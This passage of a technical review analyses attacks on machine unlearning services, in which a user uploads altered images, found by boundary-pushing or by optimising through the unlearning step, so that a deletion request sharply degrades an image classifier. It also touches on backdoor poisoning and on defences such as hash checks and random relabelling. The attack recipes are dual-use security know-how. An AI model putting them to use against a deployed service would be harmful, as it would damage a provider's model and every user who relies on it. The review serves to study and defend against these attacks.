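The first term keeps the change small, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. In the version with no particular wrong answer in view,

$$f(x') = \max\Big\{\log F_A(x') - \max_{i\neq A}\log F_i(x'),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

where $F_i(x')$ is the probability that the model returns for class $i$. This term shrinks as the strongest rival class catches up with A, and it reaches zero at the decision boundary, where the two are level. The constant $\kappa$ limits how far past the boundary the search has any reason to go. To aim at a chosen class instead, the user replaces $f$ with a version that rewards only that class.

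The user can't compute the gradient of $f$, so they estimate it one pixel value at a time. They raise the value by a tiny amount $h$, query the model, lower it by the same amount, and query again:

$$\hat g_j = \frac{f(x'+h e_j)-f(x'-h e_j)}{2h}$$

Here $e_j$ picks out the $j$-th pixel value. Hu and colleagues use a one-sided version of the same estimate. The user then moves the pixel values a little in the direction that lowers the objective and repeats. At some step the model's answer changes from A to another class. Pushing-I uploads the last image before the change, which the model still classifies correctly, and Pushing-II uploads the first image after it.

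On 50 pairs of original and altered CIFAR-10 images, the average structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1, was about 0.97 for both Pushing-I and Pushing-II. With Pushing-I, the label still matches both the picture and the model's prediction. With Pushing-II, the picture still shows an airplane but the model no longer classifies it as one, so the user has to choose between a label that matches the picture and one that matches the prediction.

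This method takes many queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues updated 128 of them per step, using two queries for each, for up to 1,000 steps, or up to 256,000 queries per run on each image. They ran the search up to nine times to find a good value of $c$. An attack that stops at the boundary would need fewer queries, but Hu and colleagues give no counts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues took about 3.4 minutes per CIFAR-10 image on a model they ran themselves. At that speed, preparing 400 images one after another would take about 23 hours, and a rate limit on a paid interface could make it much slower. The method also requires the interface to return probabilities. If it returned only the predicted class, the user would need another technique.

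### How much accuracy was lost

The main experiments used a small VGG network, a standard design for image recognition, with six convolutional layers. The user withdrew images of airplanes from CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and images of apples from CIFAR-100.

| Overall test accuracy | Before | Normal unlearning | Blending | Pushing-I | Pushing-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 400 images | 79.8% | 79.3% | 73.2% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
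| CIFAR-10, 2,000 images | 79.8% | 78.7% | 65.0% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40 images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 50.9% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 images | 51.1% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| STL-10, 40 images | 56.6% | 56.6% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| STL-10, 200 images | 56.6% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 32.8% |

When the user submitted 400 pushed images from CIFAR-10's airplane class, most of the damage was to that class. Airplane accuracy fell to about 29.5%, 52 points lower than after normal unlearning. The overall drop was equivalent to 58 points on one class, so the other nine classes lost less than a point each on average.

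With 2,000 images, the damage spread to other classes. Airplane accuracy fell to about 2%, against 70.8% after normal unlearning. That loss of roughly 69 points is little more than half of the total drop under Pushing-I, which is equivalent to 123 points summed across all classes. The other classes must therefore have lost about six points each on average. Hu and colleagues expected Pushing-I to harm mainly the submitted class, but with this many images it no longer did.

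On CIFAR-100, the overall accuracy losses were only 0.4 to 0.6 points, but accuracy on apples can fall much more. In a variant of the attack that pushed 200 apple images towards "sweet pepper", the model recognised 2 of the 100 apple test images after Pushing-I and 5 after Pushing-II, compared with 54 after normal unlearning.

On STL-10, Pushing-I lowered accuracy by less than a point, while Pushing-II lowered it by 6.9 points with 40 images and 17.4 with 200. The two uploads come from neighbouring steps of the same search and lie about equally close to the boundary, so closeness alone cannot explain the gap, and Hu and colleagues offer no explanation. They tested on only 1,000 images, so the Pushing-I losses amount to four and seven images, too few to mean much, while the 17.4-point loss amounts to 174. If the classes were balanced, only about 100 of the test images were airplanes, so much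 of that larger loss fell on other classes.

These models were not very accurate, even before unlearning. The CIFAR-10 network started at 79.8%, whereas the ResNet-18 that Ha and colleagues used scored about 94% on nearly the same task. On CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues' model started at 51.1%, about 21 points below the retrained ResNet-56 in Dolgova and Stich's main experiment. The STL-10 model classified 96.3% of its training images correctly but only 56.6% of its test images, so it had largely memorised the training set. It is hard to guess how a better model would respond. It would probably be more confident on its training images, so an honest request would produce smaller gradients and an attacker would have more room to increase them. But it might also separate the classes more cleanly, so that unlearning one airplane image would affect the others less.

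The request was also large. Few individuals would have supplied 400 of a model's 4,000 airplane photographs, though a company or a group of users acting together might have. Hu and colleagues tested no request smaller than 400 images on CIFAR-10. Deleting five times as many images, 2,000, only about doubled the overall loss of accuracy, partly because airplane accuracy had little further to fall. If the server adds up the gradients as in the formula above, 40 similar images would move the parameters about a tenth as far as 400, but the experiments do not show how much accuracy would be lost.

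### Steering the errors

When Hu and colleagues didn't target a particular wrong label, the model mostly misclassified airplanes as "bird" or "ship". They then tried to make it answer "cat" by pushing every airplane towards the boundary with that class. The table covers the 878 test airplanes that the CIFAR-10 model classified correctly before unlearning.

| Prediction afterwards | Airplane | Cat | Bird | Ship | Other |
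|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 400 images | 817 | 2 | 11 | 19 | 29 |
| Pushing-I, 400 images | 509 | 25 | 128 | 127 | 89 |
| Pushing-II, 400 images | 538 | 20 | 117 | 117 | 86 |
| Normal, 2,000 images | 708 | 5 | 53 | 58 | 54 |
| Pushing-I, 2,000 images | 26 | 378 | 100 | 214 | 160 |
| Pushing-II, 2,000 images | 31 | 247 | 164 | 281 | 155 |

The gradient calculation predicts this kind of effect. If the model splits its probability between "airplane" and "cat" on an image labelled as an airplane, gradient ascent lowers the "airplane" score and raises the "cat" score by equal amounts, and the scores for similar images should shift in the same direction.

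With 400 images, though, the user had little control over the wrong label. Only 25 of the 369 new errors under Pushing-I were cats, and aiming at "cat" also weakened the attack, leaving over 500 airplanes correctly classified instead of about 290. With 2,000 images, Pushing-I sent 44% of the errors to "cat", while Pushing-II sent 29% to "cat" and a larger share to "ship". Hu and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the malicious user can control the wrong label. The user can make one wrong answer far more common, provided they hold a large part of the class. That could still matter, for instance if one particular confusion is dangerous or profitable.

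The results for apples were similar. Of the 71 test apples that the model had originally recognised, it classified 13 as sweet peppers after normal unlearning of 200 apples, 41 after Pushing-I and 45 after Pushing-II.

### Other classes, networks and unlearning methods

Of the four CIFAR-10 classes that Hu and colleagues tried, airplanes were the most vulnerable. With 400 images, pushing airplanes lowered overall accuracy by nearly 6 points, compared with 4.0 to 4.6 for ships, 2.6 to 2.8 for horses and 2.1 to 2.5 for birds. Even a 2.1-point drop in overall accuracy is equivalent to a 21-point drop on one of the ten classes, so the effect isn't limited to airplanes.

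The experiments cover too few networks, all of them small, to show whether more accurate models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues suggest that they may be. A small ResNet, which was less accurate than the VGG network after normal unlearning (69.4% against 79.3%), lost 2.5 points under Pushing-I and 1.1 under Pushing-II. But their comparison of VGG networks of different depths showed the opposite pattern. Networks with three, four and five blocks scored 79.3%, 76.5% and 73.3% after normal unlearning, and the five-block network lost about 7.7 points under either attack, compared with 5.7 or less for the three-block network.

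The choice of unlearning method mattered far more. When the server used random relabelling instead of the first-order update, unlearning 400 pushed airplanes left the CIFAR-10 model 0.8 to 1.0 points less accurate than normal unlearning did, but almost exactly as accurate as before any unlearning. With 2,000 images the loss relative to normal unlearning was about 3 points, a quarter of the loss from the same attack against the first-order update. Losses on CIFAR-100 and STL-10 were between 0.3 and 1.7 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the random labels, which spoil the information that the attacker built into the samples, and they concede that over-unlearning is very difficult against this method. But relabelling may leave traces of the deleted data, so a provider that used it would have less assurance that the data was gone.

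These results cover two unlearning methods, one of them fairly resistant. For the other, Hu and colleagues used the settings from Warnecke and colleagues and did not report how the damage varies with the unlearning rate, $\tau$. Since $\tau$ multiplies the attacker's whole contribution, a lower rate would presumably reduce both the damage and the forgetting. They also did not report how much accuracy varies between runs, which hardly matters for a 52-point loss but does matter for the many differences below one point.

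### Do samples near the boundary carry more information?

Hu and colleagues chose to push samples to the boundary because they believe samples there are "more informative". A small change to such a sample can flip the prediction, and they compare this to entropy, which in information theory is higher when an outcome is harder to predict. A model split evenly between two classes does have a higher-entropy output (1 bit) than one that is 99% sure (about 0.08 bits). But entropy measures only the model's uncertainty about one image, and Hu and colleagues give no argument linking that uncertainty to how much the parameters depend on the image or to what the model would lose by unlearning it. They present the idea as an intuition and support it with the accuracy losses.

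The accuracy losses show that pushed images do more harm than the originals, but not that the boundary is the reason. The paper does not compare pushed images with images given random changes of the same size, or with unaltered training images near the boundary, either of which would be a direct test. The closest thing to a control is blending, which does not involve finding the boundary and lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly more than pushing did.

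The size of the gradient seems a better explanation. As in the linear case that Dolgova and Stich analyse, a sample that the model fits badly changes the model more. Pushing and blending both make the model less sure of the submitted label, but pushing does so more efficiently. Relabelling is consistent with this explanation. If the model is sure that an image shows an airplane and the server relabels it as a frog, the gradient is already large, and an attacker who moves the image to the boundary doesn't make it larger.

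Other results also suggest that closeness to the boundary is not enough by itself to damage a model. In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) unlearn images using adversarial examples much like those in Pushing-II. For each image in the forget set, they find a nearby altered version that the model misclassifies, then train the model on it as usual, with the model's own wrong answer as the label. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 this way for 20 passes on CIFAR-10, test accuracy held up well. It fell somewhat further when they trained on the altered images alone, but the model remained usable. Accuracy fell more when they used other wrong labels. They reason that the altered images do not contradict what the model has learned. Their update moves the model towards its existing answer, while gradient ascent on an airplane moves it away from the correct one. Samples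 in nearly the same place can therefore be harmless or destructive, depending on the direction of the update.

Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-Level Difficulty*, unlearned unaltered training images one at a time with four methods, including gradient ascent. Their score for each deletion combined how well the model forgot the image with how well it kept its performance on test data. Neither of their two estimates of an image's distance to the boundary clearly correlated with this score. This is limited evidence against Hu and colleagues, because the score mixes forgetting with damage and a single image can do little harm anyway. It does count against treating distance to the boundary as a general measure of a sample's importance in unlearning.

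In *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the forget set into samples that the model is confident about and samples near the boundary, which they expect the model to misclassify once it has forgotten them. They set a different target for each group, because treating all samples alike removes too much from some and too little from others. This supports the claim that samples near the boundary respond differently to unlearning, but it doesn't establish that they contain more information.

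### Data poisoning and adversarial examples

Both attacks reuse older techniques. In data poisoning, the attacker slips harmful samples into the developer's training set. Chen, Liu and colleagues used blending this way to plant a backdoor in face-recognition models, so that any face combined with a chosen pattern would pass as a particular person. About 115 blended images in a training set of around 600,000 were enough for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time. Chen, Liu and colleagues wanted the model to stay accurate on ordinary faces, because a drop in accuracy would reveal the backdoor, whereas Hu and colleagues' attacker is trying to cause that drop.

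A poisoner also has to act before training, whereas an unlearning user can contribute genuine photographs and decide to attack only when they withdraw them. In that case, a developer who screened every training sample would have found nothing wrong.

An adversarial example normally causes the model to misclassify one input. It doesn't change the parameters or affect other customers, and the attacker needs a new altered image for each new mistake. When the server unlearns a pushed image, the parameters change, and the model then makes mistakes on other people's unaltered photographs until someone repairs or replaces it. The model can still classify the pushed image itself correctly, as it does under Pushing-I. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise distinguishes attacks that manipulate a language model during unlearning from poisoning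 and adversarial inputs.

Neither blending nor pushing would work against a provider that retrained from its own records instead of using the upload. Hu and colleagues think over-unlearning might still be possible under exact unlearning, but the attacker would probably have to poison the training data first.

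## How much damage can an attacker who optimises the request do?

In both blending and pushing, the attacker guesses which images will harm the model when the server unlearns them, and uploads them without testing the guess. In Huang and colleagues' attack, the attacker instead calculates how the model will perform after the deletion and adjusts the images to make that performance as bad as possible. With white-box access and only ten altered images, they lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 retain set by 91 percentage points on average.

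### The missing membership check

Gradient ascent is meant only for a forget set drawn from the training set, $D_f \subset D$, but it runs on any labelled images the server receives. On a training image, it roughly reverses some of the steps that fitted the model to that image. If the model never trained on the image, there are no such steps to reverse, so the update only alters what the model learned from other data. Researchers normally test unlearning methods on forget sets taken from the training data, so good results in those tests don't show that the methods are safe for other uploads.

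An altered photograph violates the condition even if the user contributed the original. The two files may look the same to a person, but the altered one is a different input with a different gradient, which the attacker has chosen.

### Optimising through the unlearning step

Write $U$ for the server's unlearning method, $X'$ for the submitted images and $y$ for their labels. The attacker looks for the images that solve

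$$\max_{X'}\; L_r\big(U(\theta^*, X', y)\big)$$

where $L_r$ is again the loss on the retain set. The labels stay fixed and only the pixels change. The real aim is to raise the error rate, but accuracy moves in jumps as single predictions flip, so it has no useful gradient. The loss changes smoothly and serves as a substitute.

A white-box attacker has a copy of the model and can test the deletion on it. Huang and colleagues start from genuine training images, run the unlearning step on the copy and measure the resulting model's loss on the retain set. They then work backwards to find how each pixel affects that loss. Changing a pixel alters the gradient used in the unlearning step, which alters the new parameters and therefore the loss. Multiplying these effects together shows whether making the pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. They change all the pixels slightly in the direction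 that raises it, discard the trial model and start again from the original parameters.

The unlearning step is built from a gradient, so tracing back through it means taking the gradient of a gradient. A full table of how each pixel value affects each parameter's gradient would have more than 30 billion entries for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, and a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. The attacker needs only the product of that table with one vector, which standard software can compute without building the table. On one Nvidia A100 processor, 1,000 rounds took about 72 seconds for CIFAR-10 and between 13 and 29 minutes for ImageNet.

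Pushing relies only on the current model's answers. Huang and colleagues' attacker considers the model that unlearning would produce, and may leave an image far from any decision boundary if that makes the resulting model less accurate.

### Results with full knowledge of the model

For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues attacked the ResNet-18 that the organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition supplied to entrants. For ImageNet, they used a ResNeXt-50, a larger image network. They picked between 10 and 100 training images at random and compared a request containing the original images with one containing the optimised versions. Hu and colleagues also use the request with original images as their baseline, so the difference between the two results is over-unlearning, measured here across all classes together.

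The server took a single step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. It averaged the gradients of the submitted images, so sending more images did not by itself make the step larger. Honest requests did little harm on CIFAR-10, leaving average accuracy at 98% to 99% on the retain set and 87% to 88% on the test set.

The first three columns of figures below give the average loss over five random forget sets of each size. For each set, the attacker kept the best result from a range of attack settings. A white-box attacker could do the same by testing the attack beforehand. The last column covers an attacker who prepared the images using a different model.

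| Images submitted | CIFAR-10, retain set | CIFAR-10, test set | ImageNet, retain set | CIFAR-10, retain set, images prepared on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 points | 80.2 points | 32.0 points | 48.4 points |
| 20 | 93.2 points | 82.3 points | 79.6 points | 29.4 points |
| 50 | 91.9 points | 80.8 points | 94.8 points | 11.6 points |
| 100 | 92.4 points | 81.5 points | 96.7 points | 3.6 points |

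Ten images are 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Hu and colleagues' user needed 1% of the training data to lower overall accuracy by about six points. Optimisation can't explain the whole gap between the two results, because the network, the unlearning method and the attacker's knowledge also differ. But the comparison removes the reassurance that only a user with hundreds of images seemed able to cause over-unlearning.

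The damaged models did worse than guessing. Random answers would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the lowest test accuracy after a white-box attack was 3.6%. In one ImageNet example, accuracy on the retain set was 96.41% after the honest request and 0.04% after the altered one. A model that had simply lost its knowledge should score near chance. These models probably scored lower because the attacker maximised the loss, and cross-entropy is highest when a model is confident and wrong.

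The altered images look almost identical to the originals. When Huang and colleagues also capped the total size of the changes, the accuracy loss from 100 CIFAR-10 images fell only from 92.8 to 84.1 points, and the images became much harder for a provider's checks to catch.

Results on ImageNet varied widely for small requests. With ten images, accuracy fell by an average of 32 points, with a standard deviation of 27, and the most damaging of the five sets caused a loss of 71 points. Huang and colleagues attribute the variation to the unlearning method's sensitivity when the forget set is small, and note that an attacker could try several sizes and use whichever works best.

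### Do terms that protect the retain set help?

Huang and colleagues also attacked the two variants of gradient ascent that add a protective term, either the retain-set loss or the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's outputs. For every request size on both datasets, the most damaging of the five forget sets lowered retain accuracy by 89 to 97 points, about as much as with plain gradient ascent.

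This result is only weak evidence that the protective terms don't work, because the server processed images in batches of 128, so a request of 100 images or fewer took a single step. Before that step, the new model is identical to the original, so the divergence between their outputs is zero. Zero is the minimum, so the gradient is also zero and the term contributes nothing. The retain-set loss contributes very little because the CIFAR-10 model already classifies about 99% of those images correctly, which makes the loss nearly flat. Both terms begin to counteract the change only once the parameters have moved, and by then the deletion is over.

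A server that took many small steps would give the terms a chance to take effect, and it could also stop when accuracy began to fall. The attacker could still optimise through all of those steps, but this would take more computing time. Without an experiment that tests this, it is hard to say how much protection the terms would give.

Huang and colleagues prepared 20 images against one of the three methods and submitted them to a server running another. The largest loss was between 91 and 95 points for every combination, so the attacker did not need to know which of the three methods the server used. But if all three take nearly the same single step, this shows only that the attack still works when the method changes slightly. It gives no reason to expect that images optimised against gradient ascent would also work against relabelling.

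### Aiming at one class

To damage a single class, Huang and colleagues changed the attacker's objective to maximising the loss on that class alone. They kept only attacks that lowered accuracy on the other classes by less than 10 points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the chosen class fell by between 17.1 points (automobiles, with 20 images) and 93.6 points (cats, with 50). Averaged over the ten classes, the drop was about 67 points with 10 images and 78 with 100.

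In Hu and colleagues' attack, the user mostly damaged the model's accuracy on the class whose images they submitted, and had only loose control over other effects. In Huang and colleagues' optimised attack, the attacker chooses the target by choosing which images to include in the loss. Huang and colleagues mention no requirement that the submitted images belong to the target class, so a user who had contributed only photographs of trucks might be able to ruin the model's recognition of cats.

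A targeted attack is also harder to notice in overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the drop is still noticeable, because losing 67 to 78 points on one of the ten classes lowers overall accuracy by about seven or eight points.

### Attackers who know less

The black-box attacker cannot see the model's parameters but can obtain the loss on the retain set after each trial deletion. The user in Hu and colleagues' setting does not have access to this loss. To provide it, someone has to carry out each trial deletion, measure the loss and restore the old model.

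Huang and colleagues estimate the gradient from pairs of these measurements. They draw a random pattern of noise $\Delta$ covering all the submitted images, add it, measure the loss, subtract it instead and measure again:

$$\nabla g(X') \approx \frac{g(X'+\Delta)-g(X'-\Delta)}{2}\,\Delta$$

Here $g$ is the loss after unlearning. If adding the noise does more harm than subtracting it, the attacker moves the images towards the noise, and otherwise away from it. Each round tests both options, so 1,000 rounds need at least 2,000 trial deletions. The timed ImageNet runs averaged five noise patterns per round, which raises the total to 10,000. No ordinary provider would let a customer try thousands of deletions and undo each one, and if the trials ran on the live model, the first successful one would already have done the damage. These experiments are better understood as showing that the attacker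 doesn't need gradients, provided they can run the whole unlearning process somewhere.

On ImageNet the black-box attack was powerful but unreliable. With 50 images, accuracy on the retain set fell by an average of 55.8 points, with a standard deviation of 45.6 and a maximum of 94.6. Three attacks that destroyed nearly all of the model's accuracy and two that had no effect would produce almost exactly those figures.

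With ten ImageNet images, the black-box attack lowered accuracy by 69.0 points on average and the white-box attack by only 32.0. The white-box attack should do at least as much damage, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The white-box search probably got stuck on poor solutions, so 32 points is not the limit of what ten images can do. In *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe existing attacks in general as unstable because the loss functions are non-convex, so a search that accepts only improvements can stop at a solution that is not the best. They also find the attacks inflexible, since the attacker must fix the target in advance, and inefficient when there are several attack requests to handle.

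The black-box figures for CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. The preprint's abstract gives a test accuracy of 8.5% after the attack, and its text mentions a loss of up to 89.6 points on the retain set. But its detailed results show losses of at most 42.1 points on the retain set and 38.0 on the test set, which would leave test accuracy near 49%. The abstract that Huang and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 also gives 8.5%. Even the lower losses are serious damage from ten images, but the size of the black-box effect on CIFAR-10 is uncertain by a factor of about two.

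The harm also fell as requests grew. In the detailed CIFAR-10 results, the average accuracy loss went from 39.0 points with 10 images to 11.9 with 100. Huang and colleagues suggest that random noise estimates gradients poorly when there are many pixels to adjust, which fits what researchers know about the method. But the black-box attack did more harm on ImageNet, whose images have far more pixels than CIFAR-10's, so the number of pixels cannot be the only factor. The two experiments also differed in learning rate and in details of the search.

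#### Preparing the attack on another model

A more practical approach is to train a substitute model, use full access to it to optimise the images, and then submit them to the real service. This requires no trial deletions and no knowledge of the provider's parameters. Huang and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes and sent the resulting images to the competition model, whose training details they did not know. Ten images lowered its accuracy by 48.4 points on average and 68.0 at most.

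With 100 images, the average loss was only 3.6 points. Huang and colleagues report the pattern without explaining it. One possibility is that with 100 images the attacker can adjust about 307,000 pixel values instead of about 31,000, so the search overfits to peculiarities of the substitute that the real model does not share. If so, an attacker who optimised against several substitutes at once might do better.

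Both models were ResNet-18s trained on the same public dataset, which favours the attacker. Someone attacking a commercial service would probably have to guess the architecture and collect similar data. They would also have to choose their attack settings without seeing the effect on the target. Huang and colleagues' general measure is the best result over a range of settings. If they used it here too, a real attacker should expect to do somewhat less damage.

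#### Starting from noise or unrelated photographs

An attacker may not need to have contributed any training data. Huang and colleagues ran the black-box attack on CIFAR-10 starting from random pixels, and again from CIFAR-100 photographs that the model had not been trained on.

| Images submitted | Loss starting from random pixels | Loss starting from CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.1 points | 30.7 points |
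| 20 | 65.3 points | 26.6 points |
| 50 | 44.2 points | 14.5 points |
| 100 | 20.9 points | 8.6 points |

In the detailed black-box results, random pixels did more harm than genuine training images. Unlearning a sample changes the model more when the model fits that sample badly, and it probably fits a noise image with an arbitrary label badly from the start. Some of the 67 points may therefore come from unlearning noise rather than from the optimisation. Huang and colleagues do not report what the same noise would have done without optimisation, so the two effects can't be separated.

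These attackers still used the loss over the retain set to guide the search, so they worked without knowledge of the training data only when choosing starting images. A person would also see at once that an uploaded noise image wasn't a photograph.

### Why small changes can overturn a linear model

Huang and colleagues prove that an attack like this exists for a simple linear classifier, even though its unlearning method works perfectly on honest requests. Their theorem concerns random inputs with so many features that the inputs are almost at right angles to one another. The argument is easier to follow if we assume the right angles are exact.

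Take $n$ training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each a vector of length one and all at right angles. Each has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The learner adds up label times input:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The model classifies an input $x$ by the sign of the inner product $\langle h, x\rangle$. The margin of a training example is $y_i\langle h, x_i\rangle$, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. Inputs at right angles have an inner product of zero, so only the example's own term contributes to its margin, and every margin equals 1. By Pythagoras, $h$ has length $\sqrt n$.

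To unlearn a sample, the server subtracts its label times its input. An honest request leaves $h_r$, the sum over the retain set. The learner would have built the same model without the deleted samples, so this counts as exact unlearning. Every retained sample still has a margin of 1.

The attacker shifts each of $m$ samples a distance $\varepsilon$ along the model's own direction, with the sign of the sample's label:

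$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, y\,\frac{h}{\sqrt n}$$

When the server subtracts $y x'$, the two factors of $y$ in the added term multiply to 1. Each deletion therefore removes the sample, as it should, and also removes $\varepsilon h/\sqrt n$, a small piece of the whole model. After $m$ deletions the parameters are

$$h_u' = h_r - \frac{\varepsilon m}{\sqrt n}\,h$$

and the margin of every retained example has changed from 1 to

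$$1-\frac{\varepsilon m}{\sqrt n}$$

Suppose $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Since $\sqrt n = 100$, each altered sample lowers every retained margin by 0.005. A request with 201 altered samples, about 2% of the training data, lowers the margins by 1.005 to $-0.005$, so the model misclassifies all 9,799 retained examples. Requesting deletion of the same 201 samples without altering them would have harmed none of the retained examples.

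The model $h$ contains one copy of every labelled training sample. The attacker adds a multiple of $h$ to each upload, so the upload includes 0.005 of every sample, and the server subtracts that too. After 201 uploads, the server has subtracted slightly more than one full copy of each retained sample. The model then points in the opposite direction, so the classifier reverses its former answers on the training data.

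After 199 altered deletions in this case, the margins have shrunk to 0.005, but the model still classifies every retained example correctly. Two deletions later, it classifies none of them correctly. A provider that handled the samples one at a time and monitored only accuracy would see nothing wrong until the end. It could detect the problem earlier by monitoring the margins, which shrink steadily.

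The number of samples needed is just over $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$, so the required share of the data falls as the training set grows. With a million training samples and the same shift of 0.5, the attacker would need 2,001 samples, or 0.2%. Smaller shifts require more samples. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker would need 1,001, or 10%. The theorem allows any positive $\varepsilon$, so its "small" shifts can include 0.5, which is half the length of the sample itself.

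#### How far the theorem applies to neural networks

Huang and colleagues prove their theorem for a linear model, which lacks the non-linear structure of a neural network, and they write that the theorem "does not immediately provide any specific insight" into their experiments.

They also point out that the classifier in the theorem cannot predict new inputs well, because it has far fewer training samples than features. Under the theorem's condition, 10,000 random samples would need more than two billion features each. The attack makes such a model wrong about its training data, but the model had little accuracy on new inputs to lose. The same learner generalises when it has many more samples than features, but the theorem does not cover that case.

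The harm also builds up differently. In the linear case, the server adds together small contributions from many samples, while in the experiments it averaged the gradients. If the linear server averaged too, the attacker would lower every margin by 0.005 in total, whether they submitted one sample or a thousand, and the attack would fail. The damage that ten images do to a ResNet-18 must therefore have another cause. Huang and colleagues suspect that in a neural network, small changes to the pixels can produce much larger changes in the gradient. That fits the measured results, but they did not test it separately.

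The theorem shows that an unlearning method can match retraining exactly on every honest request and still ruin the model when the uploaded data differs from the training data, so more precise unlearning is not necessarily safer. This result doesn't depend on the details of neural networks.

### Would the attack work in a live service?

In the experiments, the server handled only the attacker's request. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) doubt that carefully crafted attacks would be easy to carry out in practice, because a large service would mix them with ordinary users' deletions. They think this mixing could weaken the attack by stabilising the model, or strengthen it by removing even more of what the model had learned. They leave the question to further research.

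Huang and colleagues use an averaged step, so honest images in the same batch dilute the attack. If the server combines 10 altered images with 90 honest ones, the altered images contribute a tenth of what they would alone. The honest images add their own gradients, but these should be small because the model fits most of those images well. An attacker who expected this could include typical honest images when rehearsing the attack and optimise for the diluted step. They would not know exactly which images would share the batch, or how earlier deletions had changed the model since they prepared the attack. The substitute-model experiment gives some idea of how much such uncertainty weakens an attack, and ten images still did considerable damage there.

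Jasiorski and colleagues also observe that the attack depends on samples the developer never trained on, and that a provider could block it by comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from files). Requiring an exact match would stop altered images, but it would also reject an honest user who had re-saved the photograph in a compressed format. Huang and colleagues tried looser comparisons that allow for this, but a cautious attacker could get past them. Even if a provider replaced every upload with its own stored copy, users could still attack the model by choosing which genuine samples to withdraw.

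The published results cover gradient ascent and its close relatives. Huang and colleagues leave other approaches to future work, including methods through which an attacker cannot take gradients. It would be informative to test random relabelling, which held up fairly well against pushing. The server draws the wrong labels after it receives the images, so the attacker cannot compute the exact update in advance, but they could optimise the average damage over many random draws. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* extends the optimisation approach to language models that write out their reasoning, using requests that contain only genuine training data. It attributes the attack's transfer between unlearning methods to the objectives those methods share. Shared objectives are also the most plausible reason that Huang and colleagues' images worked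 against all three unlearning methods they tested.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because few providers had deployed unlearning. Any provider that tested the model before releasing it would also easily notice an attack on overall accuracy, such as one that cut test accuracy from 88% to 4%, and could restore the previous parameters. It would still have to handle the deletion request, and the accuracy figure alone would not show which of the submitted images had caused the fall.

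## Can a request to delete genuine training data do the same harm?

Huang and colleagues suggest that the provider unlearn its own stored copy of each sample instead of the copy the user uploads. The user would still choose which samples to delete, and a user who planned ahead may also have chosen their contents before training. In a genuine-data request, every sample exactly matches the training set, but the user can still make both choices.

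Hu and colleagues' definition of over-unlearning can't measure this harm, because it compares the accuracy a model loses after a request with what it would lose after an honest one. When the uploaded data is genuine, the two requests are identical, so the difference is zero however much accuracy the model loses. Researchers who study requests to delete genuine data therefore use other baselines, usually an ordinary request of the same size.

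### Choosing which samples to delete

Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of CIFAR-10 training images at each of several sizes and unlearned each set by gradient ascent. After a normal request to delete ten images, the model misclassified 3.8% of the retain set. After the worst ten-image request, it misclassified 30.9%, an increase of 27 percentage points. The increase was about 91 points when an attacker with full knowledge of the model had altered the ten images.

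The 27 points probably understate how much damage a chosen set of deletions can do, because the search was weak. There are about $10^{40}$ ways to pick ten images from 50,000, and Huang and colleagues tried 3,000 of them without using any result to guide the next draw. But their attacker could choose from the whole training set and measure the damage after every trial deletion, whereas a real user can withdraw only their own images and would have to test deletions on a copy of the model. Even without an attacker, a service that handled many thousands of small requests by this method would sooner or later receive a set about as bad by chance.

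Choosing which images to delete worked best with small requests. Because the server averages the gradients, one or two images that the model fits badly can dominate a set of ten but have little weight in a set of a hundred. Huang and colleagues' results for ordinary requests fit this explanation. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 3.9 points after deletions of 10 images and 0.2 points after deletions of 100.

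Jasiorski and colleagues compared retraining with two approximate methods, Influence Unlearning and Fisher unlearning, on requests to delete 25 images. Dolgova and Stich also tested Influence Unlearning. Fisher unlearning adds random noise to the model's parameters, with more noise where changes affect its predictions less. Most of the requests covered images from a single class. For MNIST, they also tried the "worst 25 logits", presumably the 25 images for which the model gave the correct digit its lowest scores. AFHQ is a set of photographs of animal faces in three classes.

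| Test accuracy | Before deletion | Retrained | Influence (mean of 5 runs) | Fisher (mean of 5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25 sevens | 99.0% | 98.9% | 90.9% | 84.3% |
| MNIST, "worst 25 logits" | 99.0% | 98.7% | 10.9% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 deer | 91.5% | 91.0% | 80.3% | 61.7% |
| AFHQ, 25 wild animals | 99.3% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 95.9% |

With Influence Unlearning, the model either read nine digits in ten correctly or did no better than guessing, depending on which images were deleted. The 25 images were fewer than one in a thousand of the training samples. If they were indeed the ones the model fitted worst, their gradients would have been unusually large, which would explain the damage, as it does for pushed images. The choice of images made little difference to Fisher unlearning, perhaps because its noise does not depend directly on the samples in the request.

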